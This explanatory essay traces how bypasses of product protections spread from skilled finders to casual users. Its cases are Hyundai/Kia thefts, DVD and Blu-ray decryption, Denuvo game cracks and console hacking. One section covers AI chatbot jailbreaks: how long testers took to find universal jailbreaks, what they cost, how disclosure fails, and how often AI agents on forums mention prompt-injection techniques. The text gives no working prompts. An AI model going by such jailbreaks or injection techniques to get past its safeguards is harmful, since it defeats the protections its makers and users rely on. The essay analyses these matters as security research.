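# How safety bypasses spread from skilled individuals to mass users

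## How a bypass passes from the person who finds it to people who could not

A bypass is any way past a protection that a product's maker built in, such as one against copying, unapproved software or, in an AI chatbot, harmful requests. A bypass can take rare skill to find but often takes almost none to use once somebody else has found it. The finder is the person or team that first works out a bypass. A packaged bypass is one that somebody has turned into a program, a chip, a prompt, a paid service or an altered AI model, so that people can use it without knowing why it works.

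### Three kinds of skill

A run of car thefts in the United States shows how a bypass can spread outside computing. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars there without an immobilizer, the electronic lock that keeps an engine from starting unless the right key is present. Immobilizers were standard on 26% of the two makers' 2015 models and 96% of other makers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). Thieves worked out a quick way to start the cars without a key, and a group of young people known as the Kia Boys showed how easy it was in videos that went viral. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thieves took 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The cars on the road were much the same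 in both years, but far more people knew how to steal them in 2022.

Finding skill is the ability to discover a bypass, which for these cars meant knowing enough about an ignition to see the weakness. Using skill is the ability to apply a known bypass, and a short video taught nearly all of it. Domain skill is the ability to do harm with whatever the bypass unlocks. For a stolen car, that means driving, which many teenagers can more or less do. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

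The skills needed to find a bypass, to use it, and to act on what it yields vary independently. Some attacks on bank card chips take an expert to devise and still require laboratory equipment to repeat. Other flaws are trivial to use as soon as someone describes them. A person who pastes in a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past an AI model's safeguards, may need no skill to use it but still lack the training to act on the answer.

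*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has evaluators score the difficulty of working out an attack ("identification") separately from the difficulty of repeating it ("exploitation"). It assumes that a different attacker does the exploiting, using a step-by-step script from whoever identified the attack. A card gets more credit for time if the attack is slow to repeat than if it is only slow to work out. It earns 5 points if working out the attack takes more than a month, and another 8 if every repetition also takes more than a month.

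### From one find to the next

A maker's most direct defence is to make bypasses harder to find, and this has happened with AI models. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. A model generation later they needed several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at 40-fold between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request, and adds that the testers found weaknesses in every system they tried. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the testing group FAR.AI, reports that costs varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated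 $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But that cost is paid only once, so if a thousand people use the resulting jailbreak, $14,000 comes to $14 each.

Whether a bypass spreads depends on what its finder does next. The security writer Bruce Schneier listed these options in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2001): tell the developer, break into systems, or tell nobody, in which case somebody else may find the same flaw a few months later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, add publishing it on social media and selling it on a black market, and argue that AI companies push finders toward these options by making it hard to report anything. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with evidence of what it produced, and got only an automatic reply. That is one anecdote from an advocate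 of reform, but it is consistent with *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws.

Next, the finder, or a stranger with enough skill, packages the method so that others can repeat it. The number of users can then jump. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) traced software flaws through the incident records of CERT, a US centre that collects reports of computer intrusions. One flaw was in phf, a directory program that ran on web servers. Its finder posted the details in February 1996, and advisories on how to correct it followed within weeks. The first script for exploiting it appeared in June. Reported intrusions climbed steeply from August and continued until November 1998. After two more cases, Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automating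 the exploitation of a flaw, and not just disclosing it, sets off widespread intrusion. As they concede, three cases cannot fully separate the two, since a script always comes after some disclosure. The phf case is also a slightly odd example, because intruders could easily exploit that flaw without a script.

A package can also fail to work. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, ran 1,223 attempts with ready-made attack tools against a test network of 204 vulnerable machines. Eight succeeded, all with the same tool. They concluded that such attacks remain too complicated for novices who cannot tune them. This is the best evidence against the idea that publishing a tool lets everyone use it effectively. It also suggests that a package's success depends a good deal on how similar its targets are to one another, as Kias without immobilizers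 are.

Distribution takes hardly any skill. Forum members, friends, video makers and shopkeepers all do it, sometimes without sharing a file. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), for example, describes how children tell each other practical ways to get past social media age checks. But people who know a method must be willing to share it. ENISA treats full sharing between the first attacker and later ones as a worst case, and notes that rival criminal groups working for profit may prefer to keep a method to themselves. Platforms can also remove posts, and courts can act against sellers. Once a user has the package, few obstacles remain, though the user may lack domain skill, the product's maker may ban the account or device, or the police may intervene.

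The maker's engineers then repair the flaw, but somebody still has to install the repair, which can take a long time. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of flaws in the Linux software beneath Android, found that fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux's developers to Google's Pixel phones, based on only eight pairings of a flaw with a phone model. Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update in February 2023. By December 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais in the Highway Loss Data Institute's records had it.

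The update helped. Theft claims were 46% less frequent for upgraded cars than for the rest, after the analysts adjusted for model, place, driver and other differences. But the states that pursued the two companies alleged that thieves could, and often did, get past the new software, and Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for 500 million* (2025) mentions a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix. A second bypass could explain the thefts that continued. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) gives another explanation, which is that the update protects a car only if the driver locks it with the key fob, and many people use the switch on the door. In the December 2025 settlement, the makers agreed to fit a metal guard around the ignition, which they estimate could cost more than $500 million.

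Fixing a bypass also affects when someone finds the next one. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) assumes that attackers have limited resources and must choose between building a new exploit and keeping an old one. In this model, attackers develop new exploits in response to software updates rather than the disclosure of new flaws, because an attacker whose tool still works has little reason to look for another.

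### Why one capable user is enough

In 2002 four authors at Microsoft set out a general argument that copy protection would lose to this process. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, were concerned with music, films and software. By "darknet" they meant all the means people use to share such things, from swapped discs to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

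1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy an object if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. High-bandwidth channels connect the users.

The skill of the average user therefore hardly matters, because once an expert somewhere gets the object out, everyone else copies it. The paper gives no figures for this, but rough arithmetic shows how strong the effect is. If one buyer in a million can defeat a protection, independently of the others, and ten million people buy the product, the expected number of buyers who can defeat it is ten, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. If the protection were ten times harder, so that only one buyer in ten million could defeat it, the chance of at least one such buyer would still be 63%.

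The paper calls the worst kind of failure "break-once, break everywhere", or BOBE. A protection is BOBE-weak if a break worked out on one client, such as one player or one copy of a program, also works on every other client of that class. It is BOBE-strong if knowledge from breaking one client is useless on the rest. The paper's example of a BOBE-weak system is DVD protection, which the program DeCSS broke. The distinction matters less for films than it might seem, because even with a BOBE-strong system, breaking one player yields an unprotected copy of the film, and whoever receives that copy needs no bypass.

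The argument holds only if the copies are identical, or at least fail in the same way. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, notes that if each connected device holds its own key, the loss of one key breaks one device and is not catastrophic, unless the attacker also finds an easy way to recover keys from the others. By contrast, under ENISA's scoring, when the first attacker extracts a master key common to every card, the card earns no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key and later attackers have no work to do.

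A bypass must also be easy to distribute. Biddle and colleagues write that even "BOBE-weak" systems, which a single break can defeat everywhere, are highly effective if people share only within isolated circles of friends, but that even sophisticated systems fail if copies reach every interested person instantly. Real networks lie in between, and they wanted someone to measure how fast copies spread through them. When people shared cassettes and floppy disks, a copy could take weeks to arrive. Legal action later closed the big public music servers and then Napster, which kept its searchable index in one place. Biddle and colleagues expected sharing among friends to survive such shutdowns, because a few enthusiasts who belong to several circles are enough to carry popular titles from one to another.

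The remaining requirement is that the maker cannot change the protection after release. Some protections are renewable, meaning the maker can alter them later with an update, a replacement key or a new filter. The paper notes that vendors build systems this way, but says little about the consequences. An update may prevent the next film from leaking, but it cannot recall one that has already been copied. A shared chatbot prompt, however, is useful only while the safeguard still fails, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can change the safeguard for every user at once. The 2002 argument therefore applies in full to leaked files, but only in part to bypasses that have to work again each time they are used.

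### Reach, lifetime and what the counts miss

A bypass's reach is the share of interested people who obtain it without finding it themselves, and its lifetime is how long it keeps working after someone first shares it. Lifetime is hard to measure even in well-documented cases. A fix for the phf flaw existed within weeks of disclosure, but the flaw kept working for more than two and a half years on machines whose owners had not applied it.

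Nobody directly observes how many people a bypass reaches, so researchers use proxies. Download counts are the obvious one, but they include curious people, repeat visitors and automated scrapers, and they miss copies that friends share with each other.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracks forums where AI agents post and finds that 1,586 agents in 288 communities mentioned injection techniques, which are ways of slipping hostile instructions into an AI system's input. The study measures exposure and does not claim that any agent learned to use the techniques. It argues that exposure must come before adoption and so limits how fast adoption can happen. This holds only if the exposure happens on the forums studied.

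Votes on a sharing site are a slightly closer measure of use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses them to reconstruct the popularity of jailbreak prompts through 2023. It assumes that novices pick prompts with high vote totals, while experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. This assumption is only a reasonable guess, and the saved copies of the site are uneven, with several for some days and none for others.

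The time between the first post about a bypass and its appearance on other platforms roughly indicates how fast it spreads. This measure misses earlier private circulation and depends on which platforms the researchers watched and how often. Device bans count only the users a manufacturer caught. A jump in bans may reflect more users or better detection, and people who keep a modified device offline may never be counted.

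Records of harm are also incomplete, though they look more reliable. CERT's figures came from sites that chose to report, and Arbaugh and colleagues warn that attackers and administrators both lose interest in an old flaw, so reports fall while the flaw remains. Insurance claims for the Hyundais and Kias are better data than most bypasses generate, but they are still hard to interpret. Upgraded cars had 50% more vandalism claims than the others, which the Highway Loss Data Institute thinks may reflect thieves who tried, failed and left a broken window. A count of thefts alone would have missed those attempts. It would also have left out the people who watched the videos and considered stealing a car but did not try, and their number is needed to calculate reach.

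## Cracked copy protection on DVDs, Blu-ray discs and PC games

DVDs went on sale in the United States in 1997, protected by the Content Scramble System (CSS). The studios encrypted the film on each disc and gave the keys needed to play it only to manufacturers who signed a licence and promised secrecy. Biddle and colleagues used the failure of CSS as their example of "break once, break everywhere". That failure also led to a major court case over a packaged bypass.

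### DeCSS

Three people who knew each other from online chat broke CSS in September 1999. A Norwegian appeal court later described how they divided the work. One, known only by a pseudonym, worked out the method from a software DVD player whose maker had hidden its key badly. Another wrote the decryption code. Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, added a simple Windows interface and posted the finished program, DeCSS, on the web in October. Johansen's name became attached to the bypass, although he did more to package it than to find it.

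CSS allowed the licensors to block a leaked player key on future discs. Each disc carried its own key, encrypted separately under the key of every licensed player, so the licensors could omit the copy made for the leaked one. But then that player's owners could not have watched new films, and the leaked key would still have unlocked existing discs. Within weeks, another programmer, Frank Stevenson, made this option pointless by publishing an analysis showing that the cipher was weak enough for a home computer to work out the remaining keys. Fixing that would have required a new cipher, which the players already sold could not run.

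Eight film studios sued in New York in January 2000 under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section bans getting past a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately bans making, importing or offering tools for doing so. The second ban covers a tool if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if somebody markets it for circumvention. If a measure restricts copying rather than access, the section bans the tools but leaves circumvention to ordinary copyright law. The ban on circumvention itself took effect only in October 2000, so the DVD case was entirely about supplying tools.

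Shawn Reimerdes, for whom *Universal v. Reimerdes* is named, settled early. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, went to trial. In January Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take DeCSS off the magazine's website. Corley complied, but the site kept linking to other sites that offered the program, and by July it listed nearly 500. At the trial Michael Shamos, an expert for the studios, testified that he and an assistant had tested what a DeCSS user could do. They decrypted a DVD of *Sleepless in Seattle*, compressed the film and swapped it with a stranger online for a copy of *The Matrix*. The swap took about six hours.

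The defence argued that Johansen's group wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player existed. Section 1201 has an exception for making programs work together, but Kaplan held that it did not cover posting DeCSS publicly. The final order, in August 2000, also prohibited the links. An appeal court upheld the order in *Universal v. Corley* in November 2001. The judges accepted that computer code is a form of speech but found that the order targeted what the program does, which the government has more freedom to regulate.

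In his written opinion, Kaplan also compared the spread of DeCSS to an infection that passes from person to person, since everyone who downloaded it could pass it on. Such an infection continues after the first patient recovers, whereas a poisoned well stops making people ill once somebody closes it. This raised the objection that an injunction against one magazine would achieve nothing. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he granted the injunction, partly as a warning to others.

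The litigation seems to have failed to make DeCSS scarce. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem, and David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept an online gallery of such versions. Somebody also released a harmless, unrelated program under the same name and invited people to host it to waste the lawyers' time, which is one reason to be careful with the figure of 500 sites. In California, the body that licensed CSS sued separately over the loss of its trade secrets. An appeal court there held in 2004 that, even before the first injunction, DeCSS had probably spread too far for any secret to remain.

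Norwegian prosecutors, by contrast, lost their case against Johansen. They charged him in 2002 under a law against breaking into other people's data. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and the appeal court did the same that December, mainly because he had bought the films and was entitled to watch them. Norway did not ban circumvention tools until 2005. By the second acquittal, DeCSS was more than four years old, and other programmers had written decryption software that did not need a leaked player key.

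### The key of 2007

Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD, which both arrived in 2006, used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), a form of copy protection designed to survive a leak. Every player holds its own set of secret keys. Each disc carries a key needed to decrypt its film, encrypted several times, once for each group of players that the administrators still trust. If somebody extracts the keys from one player, the administrators redraw the groups on future discs to exclude that player.

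Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, who published the underlying scheme in 2001, proved that when *r* players are excluded, the rest can always be divided into at most 2*r* − 1 groups, however many players there are in total. A disc needs one locked copy of its key for each group, so excluding 100 players out of a billion takes at most 199 copies.

The system's weak point is that any one group's key is enough to open a disc. In February 2007 a member of a video forum found such a key. Every disc then on sale carried a copy of its media key encrypted with that group key, so a number short enough to fit on one line could open them all.

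In April the AACS administrators sent letters demanding that websites and Google remove the key. On 1 May, Digg, a site where users voted news stories onto the front page, began deleting posts that contained it. Users reposted the key and voted for those posts until they filled the front page. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the site would stop deleting them, whatever the consequences. A Google search for the key returned about 9,400 results on the afternoon of 1 May and nearly 300,000 by the next morning. The BBC reported almost 700,000 at the end of the week. Seltzer writes in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* that attempts to suppress such keys and code have often "spurred even more gleeful, widespread distribution".

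Google's result counts are rough, but the jump is too large to be an artefact. It is less clear whether the reposting led to much more copying. To use the key, a person needed a suitable disc drive and software that could apply it, and most of those who posted it were making a point about censorship. People who wanted to copy films could use a program that handled the decryption for them, such as the one sold by SlySoft, a company in Antigua. The episode is therefore good evidence that a takedown can greatly increase the number of people who see the material, but weak evidence that it increases the number who use it.

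Meanwhile the administrators replaced the key. Owners of the affected software players had to install an update, and discs released from late May carried redrawn groups, so the old key did not work on them. The new key leaked about a week before those discs reached the shops, apparently from an advance copy of the *Matrix* films.

So the replaceable keys protected only newer discs. Discs sold before late May could always be copied, because nobody can alter a disc in a customer's house. For newer discs, somebody had to find a new key each time, and users had to keep their copying software up to date, whereas with DeCSS one discovery had been enough. The change also favoured sellers like SlySoft, which could charge for doing the work repeatedly.

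### What a few weeks are worth to a game publisher

PC game publishers have largely settled for delaying cracks. Many of them buy Denuvo, a program that makes it hard to tamper with a game or with the digital rights management (DRM) that checks whether the player has paid. Its maker, an Austrian company also called Denuvo, belongs to the security firm Irdeto. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026), Irdeto knows it cannot defeat piracy and wants games to stay uncracked for weeks. Publishers make most of their sales in the first weeks after release.

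A crack is a patch that lets a game run without its protection. Against Denuvo, crackers traditionally had to trace and disable the checks in each game separately, which could take months. In that sense Denuvo is much stronger than CSS, where one program opened every disc. But once one person has cracked a game, everyone else can use that crack. McNally (2026) describes in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* how pirated copies pass quickly from private sharing sites to public ones, within reach of "the most casual of freeloaders".

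William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated what the delay is worth in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (2024). Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo released between September 2014 and December 2022 on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann used Steam reviews and player counts as stand-ins, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

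Simply comparing the earnings of cracked and uncracked games would mislead if crackers targeted the biggest hits first, or the flops. To avoid this problem, Volckmann chose to "exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage that TweakTown quotes. If luck largely decides when a game is cracked, games still uncracked at the same age show roughly what it would have earned if it had stayed protected. This assumption has some support, as heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked any faster than others.

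The estimated loss depends heavily on when the crack appears. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss at about 20% for a game cracked in its first week, about 5% for a crack six weeks after release, and close to zero at twelve weeks. These are shares of the total revenue the game would have earned if Denuvo had held. A game that would have made $50 million therefore loses about $10 million to a crack in the first week and $2.5 million to one in the sixth.

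Press accounts of the average loss differ slightly. Slashdot gives 19% of revenue, while heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. These may be different measures, but both accounts report the same decline with time.

Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks "with minimal losses" and perhaps win over some customers who dislike DRM. Square Enix, for example, often removes it about half a year after release, according to InternetUA's *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

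The study's main weakness is that it uses reviews and player counts in place of sales data. These track revenue only if a crack does not change how much buyers pay or how they behave afterwards. All 86 games had Denuvo from the start, so the estimates leave out anyone who refused to buy a game because of it. They also leave out what publishers pay for the protection. Still, the study is much better evidence than the industry's own figures. The Entertainment Software Association (ESA), a trade group for game companies, counted 15,484,145 people sharing the releases of one popular pirate site between March and August 2026. It put the loss at $1,083,735,308.55, or $69.99 per person. Van der Sar's *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker ‘voices38’* points to a footnote showing that the calculation treats everyone who downloaded a game as a lost sale at full price.

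### Denuvo and its crackers in 2025 and 2026

Late in 2025 crackers found a way to avoid most of this work by using a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, to feed Denuvo false information without changing the game itself. Such bypasses are much easier to develop than patches. In early 2026 pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its release and several other big games on their first day. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that by the spring crackers were claiming to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality headsets. Crackers had needed to break each game separately, but they were now much closer to having one method that worked on all of them.

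Users of the hypervisor method, however, had to switch off protections that Windows uses against malicious software, and the method worked badly on many computers with Intel processors. An administrator of the forum where crackers developed the method warned that a flaw in the bypass could give an attacker complete control of a user's machine. TorrentFreak wondered whether the average pirate would read such warnings.

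Repackers helped these bypasses reach more users. A repacker bundles somebody else's crack with a compressed copy of the game, so that a user only has to run an installer. The best known, FitGirl, at first refused to handle hypervisor bypasses, saying that no game was worth the possible damage to a computer. After the bypass developers removed some of the riskier requirements, FitGirl began publishing them with a warning label and a promise to replace them with ordinary cracks when those appeared. Within a few months of their invention, hypervisor bypasses were therefore available to people with less technical patience and less willingness to take risks than the first users.

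In March, Irdeto promised updated protection that would not slow games down. By September it also faced a revival of ordinary cracks. An anonymous cracker called voices38 had defeated *Doom: The Dark Ages* in 2025 and was now getting faster. InternetUA reports that over the weekend of 5 and 6 September 2026, voices38 and a second cracker released cracks for a string of well-known games, six of them within one day. Most of the games were old enough that Volckmann's estimates would put the loss near zero (*Mortal Kombat 1* dates from 2023). The recent games were more worrying for Irdeto. The protection on *Pragmata* lasted about a month, and the protection on *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* failed almost as soon as the game reached Steam.

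Linear interpolation between Volckmann's figures for the first and sixth weeks gives a loss of roughly a tenth of revenue for a game cracked one month after release. This is a guess, but it suggests that Denuvo still protected some of *Pragmata*'s revenue. The 20% estimate may be too high for games bypassed on the first day, because it comes from a period before hypervisor bypasses, which require players to switch off their computer's defences. Some would-be pirates will not do that, though nobody appears to have measured how many.

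### Whom the circumvention ban restrains

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks for 26 games. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, points out that Denuvo doesn't own the copyright to any of these games. It can sue because the DMCA lets anyone harmed by a circumvention bring a claim, and Denuvo argues that cracks damage its business of selling protection. It asked for damages and for an order covering all games that use its protection, including future ones. The list of 26 games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it because voices38 had released more cracks.

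In 2011 Seltzer, a lawyer then at Princeton, argued that section 1201 holds back companies that build media products openly but does "little to restrain" pirates. The case is a good test of that argument. A company has to obey because, unlike an anonymous programmer, it has an address, assets and customers within easy reach of a court.

Court orders stopped companies from selling DVD copying programs, but free ones remained available. 321 Studios sold its program through ordinary retailers until a court stopped it in February 2004, and the company closed that August. In 2009 the film studios also won an order against RealDVD, a program from RealNetworks, even though it kept the films it saved to the buyer's computer encrypted so that the buyer could not pass them around. Throughout this period, anyone could get a free program that removed the encryption altogether.

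Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention. In 2010 these included phone jailbreaking and university teachers taking short clips from DVDs. But, as Seltzer notes, an exemption covers only the act of circumvention, and it gives nobody in the United States a right to supply the tool. A film lecturer may therefore legally bypass CSS to take a clip, although no American company may sell a program for that purpose.

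It is harder to judge whether the ban does little to pirates, though the case of the game cracker voices38 seems at first to show that. According to *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026), a judge let Denuvo demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, but only after Denuvo had cut its requests from 46 to nine. Denuvo learned little from them. Discord held no email address, phone number or internet address for the account. Reddit raised eleven objections and refused to produce anything. Valve handed over records for seven Steam accounts, which had seven different email addresses, differing billing names and activity in countries from Brazil to Kazakhstan. *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* (Van der Sar) adds that one of the accounts was closed on the day the judge approved the requests.

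In late November Denuvo asked for an extension to 15 March to pursue email companies, internet providers and the cracker's cryptocurrency payments. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, expects these efforts to fail. New cracks have continued to appear, most recently for *Phantom Blade Zero*.

But the lawsuit did affect people Denuvo had not sued. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that the group disbanded within two weeks of the lawsuit, after a member cited legal action as a concern. If that concern was the real reason, the threat of legal action drove out the crackers who had been beating Denuvo on release day and left the one who usually takes longer. This is much the kind of deterrence Kaplan hoped for in 2000, and it counts against the stronger version of Seltzer's claim. But it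 is one case, and other people can still develop the method.

Seltzer also argued, more carefully, that legal pressure pushes people toward small, scattered operations that "trade mass reach for persistence". The Denuvo case clearly shows the persistence but not the loss of reach. The ESA argues in its October filing that each new crack "unlocks an entire downstream market" of repackers and sharing sites. The site of one repacker, FitGirl, had 41.77 million visits in August 2026, although several countries block it, and it removed none of the links that the ESA complained about in the preceding year. RuTracker, a Russian site, complied with 3% of the notices it received, and another repacker with 22%.

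A court order against voices38 could still help Denuvo with companies that do respond to American courts. Van der Sar thinks even a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant never appears, would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. The original voices38 Reddit account has disappeared, and the cracker has posted from a new one that spells the name with a zero.

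## Modified game consoles and jailbroken iPhones

Unlike PC game publishers, console makers design the machine that runs the games, so they can build it to reject any software they have not approved. This blocks copied games and also homebrew, which is software that hobbyists write for a console without the maker's permission. Apple put a similar lock on the iPhone in 2007.

### The original Xbox

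Microsoft's Xbox, launched in late 2001, was essentially a cheap PC. The company sold it at a loss and needed buyers to spend money on games. A small block of secret code inside one of the console's chips checked the next piece of software to run, that software checked the next, and so on up to the game. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002), Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, described how he extracted the secret code.

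Huang decided against opening the chip, which would have taken an electron microscope. Commercial analysers that could read the data passing between two chips cost more than $25,000, so he designed a circuit board that cost $33 to make and connected it to a programmable chip he already had from his thesis work. Working under a microscope, he soldered the board to metal tracks about a third of a millimetre apart. The equipment was cheap, but few people could have designed it. A former Microsoft employee confirmed that the Xbox's developers had thought nobody could tap that connection, according to *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005). Every Xbox contained the same secret, so Huang had to extract it only once.

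Michael Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a group of hobbyists who wanted to run the free operating system Linux on the console. His paper shows how quickly using a bypass came to require less skill. The first modchips, add-on chips that change how a console starts up, needed 31 soldered wires. After people noticed a simpler connection that Microsoft used in the factory, modchip makers switched to designs with nine wires. Some companies later replaced the solder with spring-loaded pins, so a buyer could fit a chip in minutes.

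In July 2003, about 14 months after Huang's paper, the project published a method that didn't require a chip. It relied on flaws in how several games handled saved games, which players could carry on an ordinary USB stick. A user with one of those games and a doctored save could run Linux, although making the change permanent still meant soldering one joint. The project then found a flaw in the console's main menu and combined it with the saved-game method in a package called MechInstaller, which let users make the change permanent without opening the case.

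Each bypass also made the next one easier to find. Steil notes that the project could look for flaws in games only because it already had modified consoles to study them on.

Microsoft tried to fix both the console's chips and its software. After Huang published, it threw away thousands of chips containing the old secret and made new ones. The project extracted the new secret within two weeks of the revised consoles appearing. Microsoft later corrected the menu program, then blocked its old version, and then blocked a second program with the same flaw. The hobbyists moved to a third program, which Microsoft could not block because online games ran it every time they started.

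### Do hobbyists do the pirates' work?

Microsoft used a single security system on the Xbox to keep out Linux users, homebrew developers and people who wanted copied games. Steil considers this a mistake. The groups had little in common, but they all needed to break the same system, so each could use the others' results. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and according to Steil, no Linux hackers attacked it.

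The Xbox Linux Project tried to keep its work away from pirates. It had a working saved-game method in January 2003 and contacted Microsoft, hoping to keep the method secret in exchange for an approved way to run Linux. Microsoft ignored it, and the project eventually released the method in deliberately obscure code that would run only Linux. Its members expected this to slow pirates down but not stop them.

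Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) extends the argument to about a dozen devices. For each, it lists how long the protection lasted, why people broke it and what else this made possible. The original Xbox's protection lasted four months, the Xbox 360's twelve and the Wii's one. The motive was nearly always Linux or homebrew, with piracy as a side effect. Among the older devices, the exception is the PlayStation 2, for which Steil's table gives piracy as the motive.

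Readers objected strongly in the comments below the article. Several pointed out that the table omits a 2006 change to the Xbox 360's disc drive, made solely to play copied games. Felix Domke, who had opened the same console to homebrew, replied that the drive was a separate target but conceded that it might deserve its own row. Another commenter claimed to have written a console hack for piracy and added restrictions on copying as cover. Nobody can check that story, but the evidence about motives has a real weakness, since most of it comes from the hackers themselves, who had legal reasons to prefer the homebrew explanation.

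Homebrew users were also a small minority. Fail Overflow's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), a conference talk by a team that had broken the Wii's security, put the number of people using the team's free Homebrew Channel at one million, out of about 73 million consoles sold, or 1.4%. Uptake was this low even though the team had worked hard to keep the package from damaging anything. Still, the thesis requires only that a few skilled people want homebrew badly enough, not that it be popular.

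### The PlayStation 3 with and without Linux

The PlayStation 3 comes close to an experiment, because Sony allowed Linux and then withdrew it. From 2006 an option called OtherOS let any owner install Linux, with limited access to the graphics hardware. Nobody broke the console's main protection for more than three years. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS. George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone in 2007, announced a partial break in January 2010. Sony responded in April with an update that removed OtherOS from older consoles too. Owners who refused the update lost access to online play. In August a company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run homebrew software and copied games.

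The PlayStation 3 went almost four years without being hacked. Steil argued at the 2010 talk that the count should start when Sony closed the system, which reduces the figure to 12 months, the same as for the Xbox 360. He also conceded that correlation is not causation. Fail Overflow's simpler explanation was that the hackers were the people who used OtherOS, and that Sony had annoyed them.

This timing fits the thesis well, but PSJailbreak itself does not, because it was a commercial product and piracy seems to have been a main reason for making it. Steil acknowledges that the usual order was reversed, because the company made the discovery and hobbyists then copied it onto other devices and gave it away. Some readers also doubted that anyone could have developed PSJailbreak in the four months after the April update. If work began earlier, Sony's removal of Linux from older consoles cannot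 have prompted it, though the slim model still could have. OtherOS may have kept many hackers content, but it also helped Hotz, who ran his attack from inside Linux.

At the end of 2010, Fail Overflow showed that a mistake in Sony's use of digital signatures let outsiders approve their own software. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, the team denied wanting to help pirates and credited OtherOS with keeping the console secure for so long. Hotz published an important key soon afterwards. Sony sued, and in April 2011 it announced in PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* that the two sides had settled and Hotz had accepted a permanent injunction.

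An update in March 2011 closed the hole for people who installed it, and further keys did not leak until late 2012. GamesIndustry.biz had been too pessimistic in expecting the damage to be almost impossible to repair without making existing games unplayable.

The case therefore supports a modest version of Steil's thesis. Allowing Linux probably reduced the number of capable people trying to break the console, and withdrawing it brought some of them back. The case does not show that pirates depend on hobbyists, because a seller of piracy devices broke the console before the hobbyists did.

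### The Xbox One and its developer mode

Steil, Huang and Domke attended Microsoft's BlueHat security conference in 2007. *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, describes a friendly meeting with the designer of the Xbox 360's protection. According to another post on the blog, the visitors told Microsoft that locking out low-level programming would never work, and they hoped its future devices might allow homebrew.

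In March 2016, Microsoft announced a developer mode for ordinary Xbox One consoles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit* (2016). Owners install an app that lets them switch between developer mode and the normal retail mode. Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains that owners can run their own software in developer mode, but not retail games. This separates two of the groups that the original Xbox had united, because it gives hobbyists the access they want without helping pirates. It is unclear whether the 2007 visit influenced Microsoft's decision.

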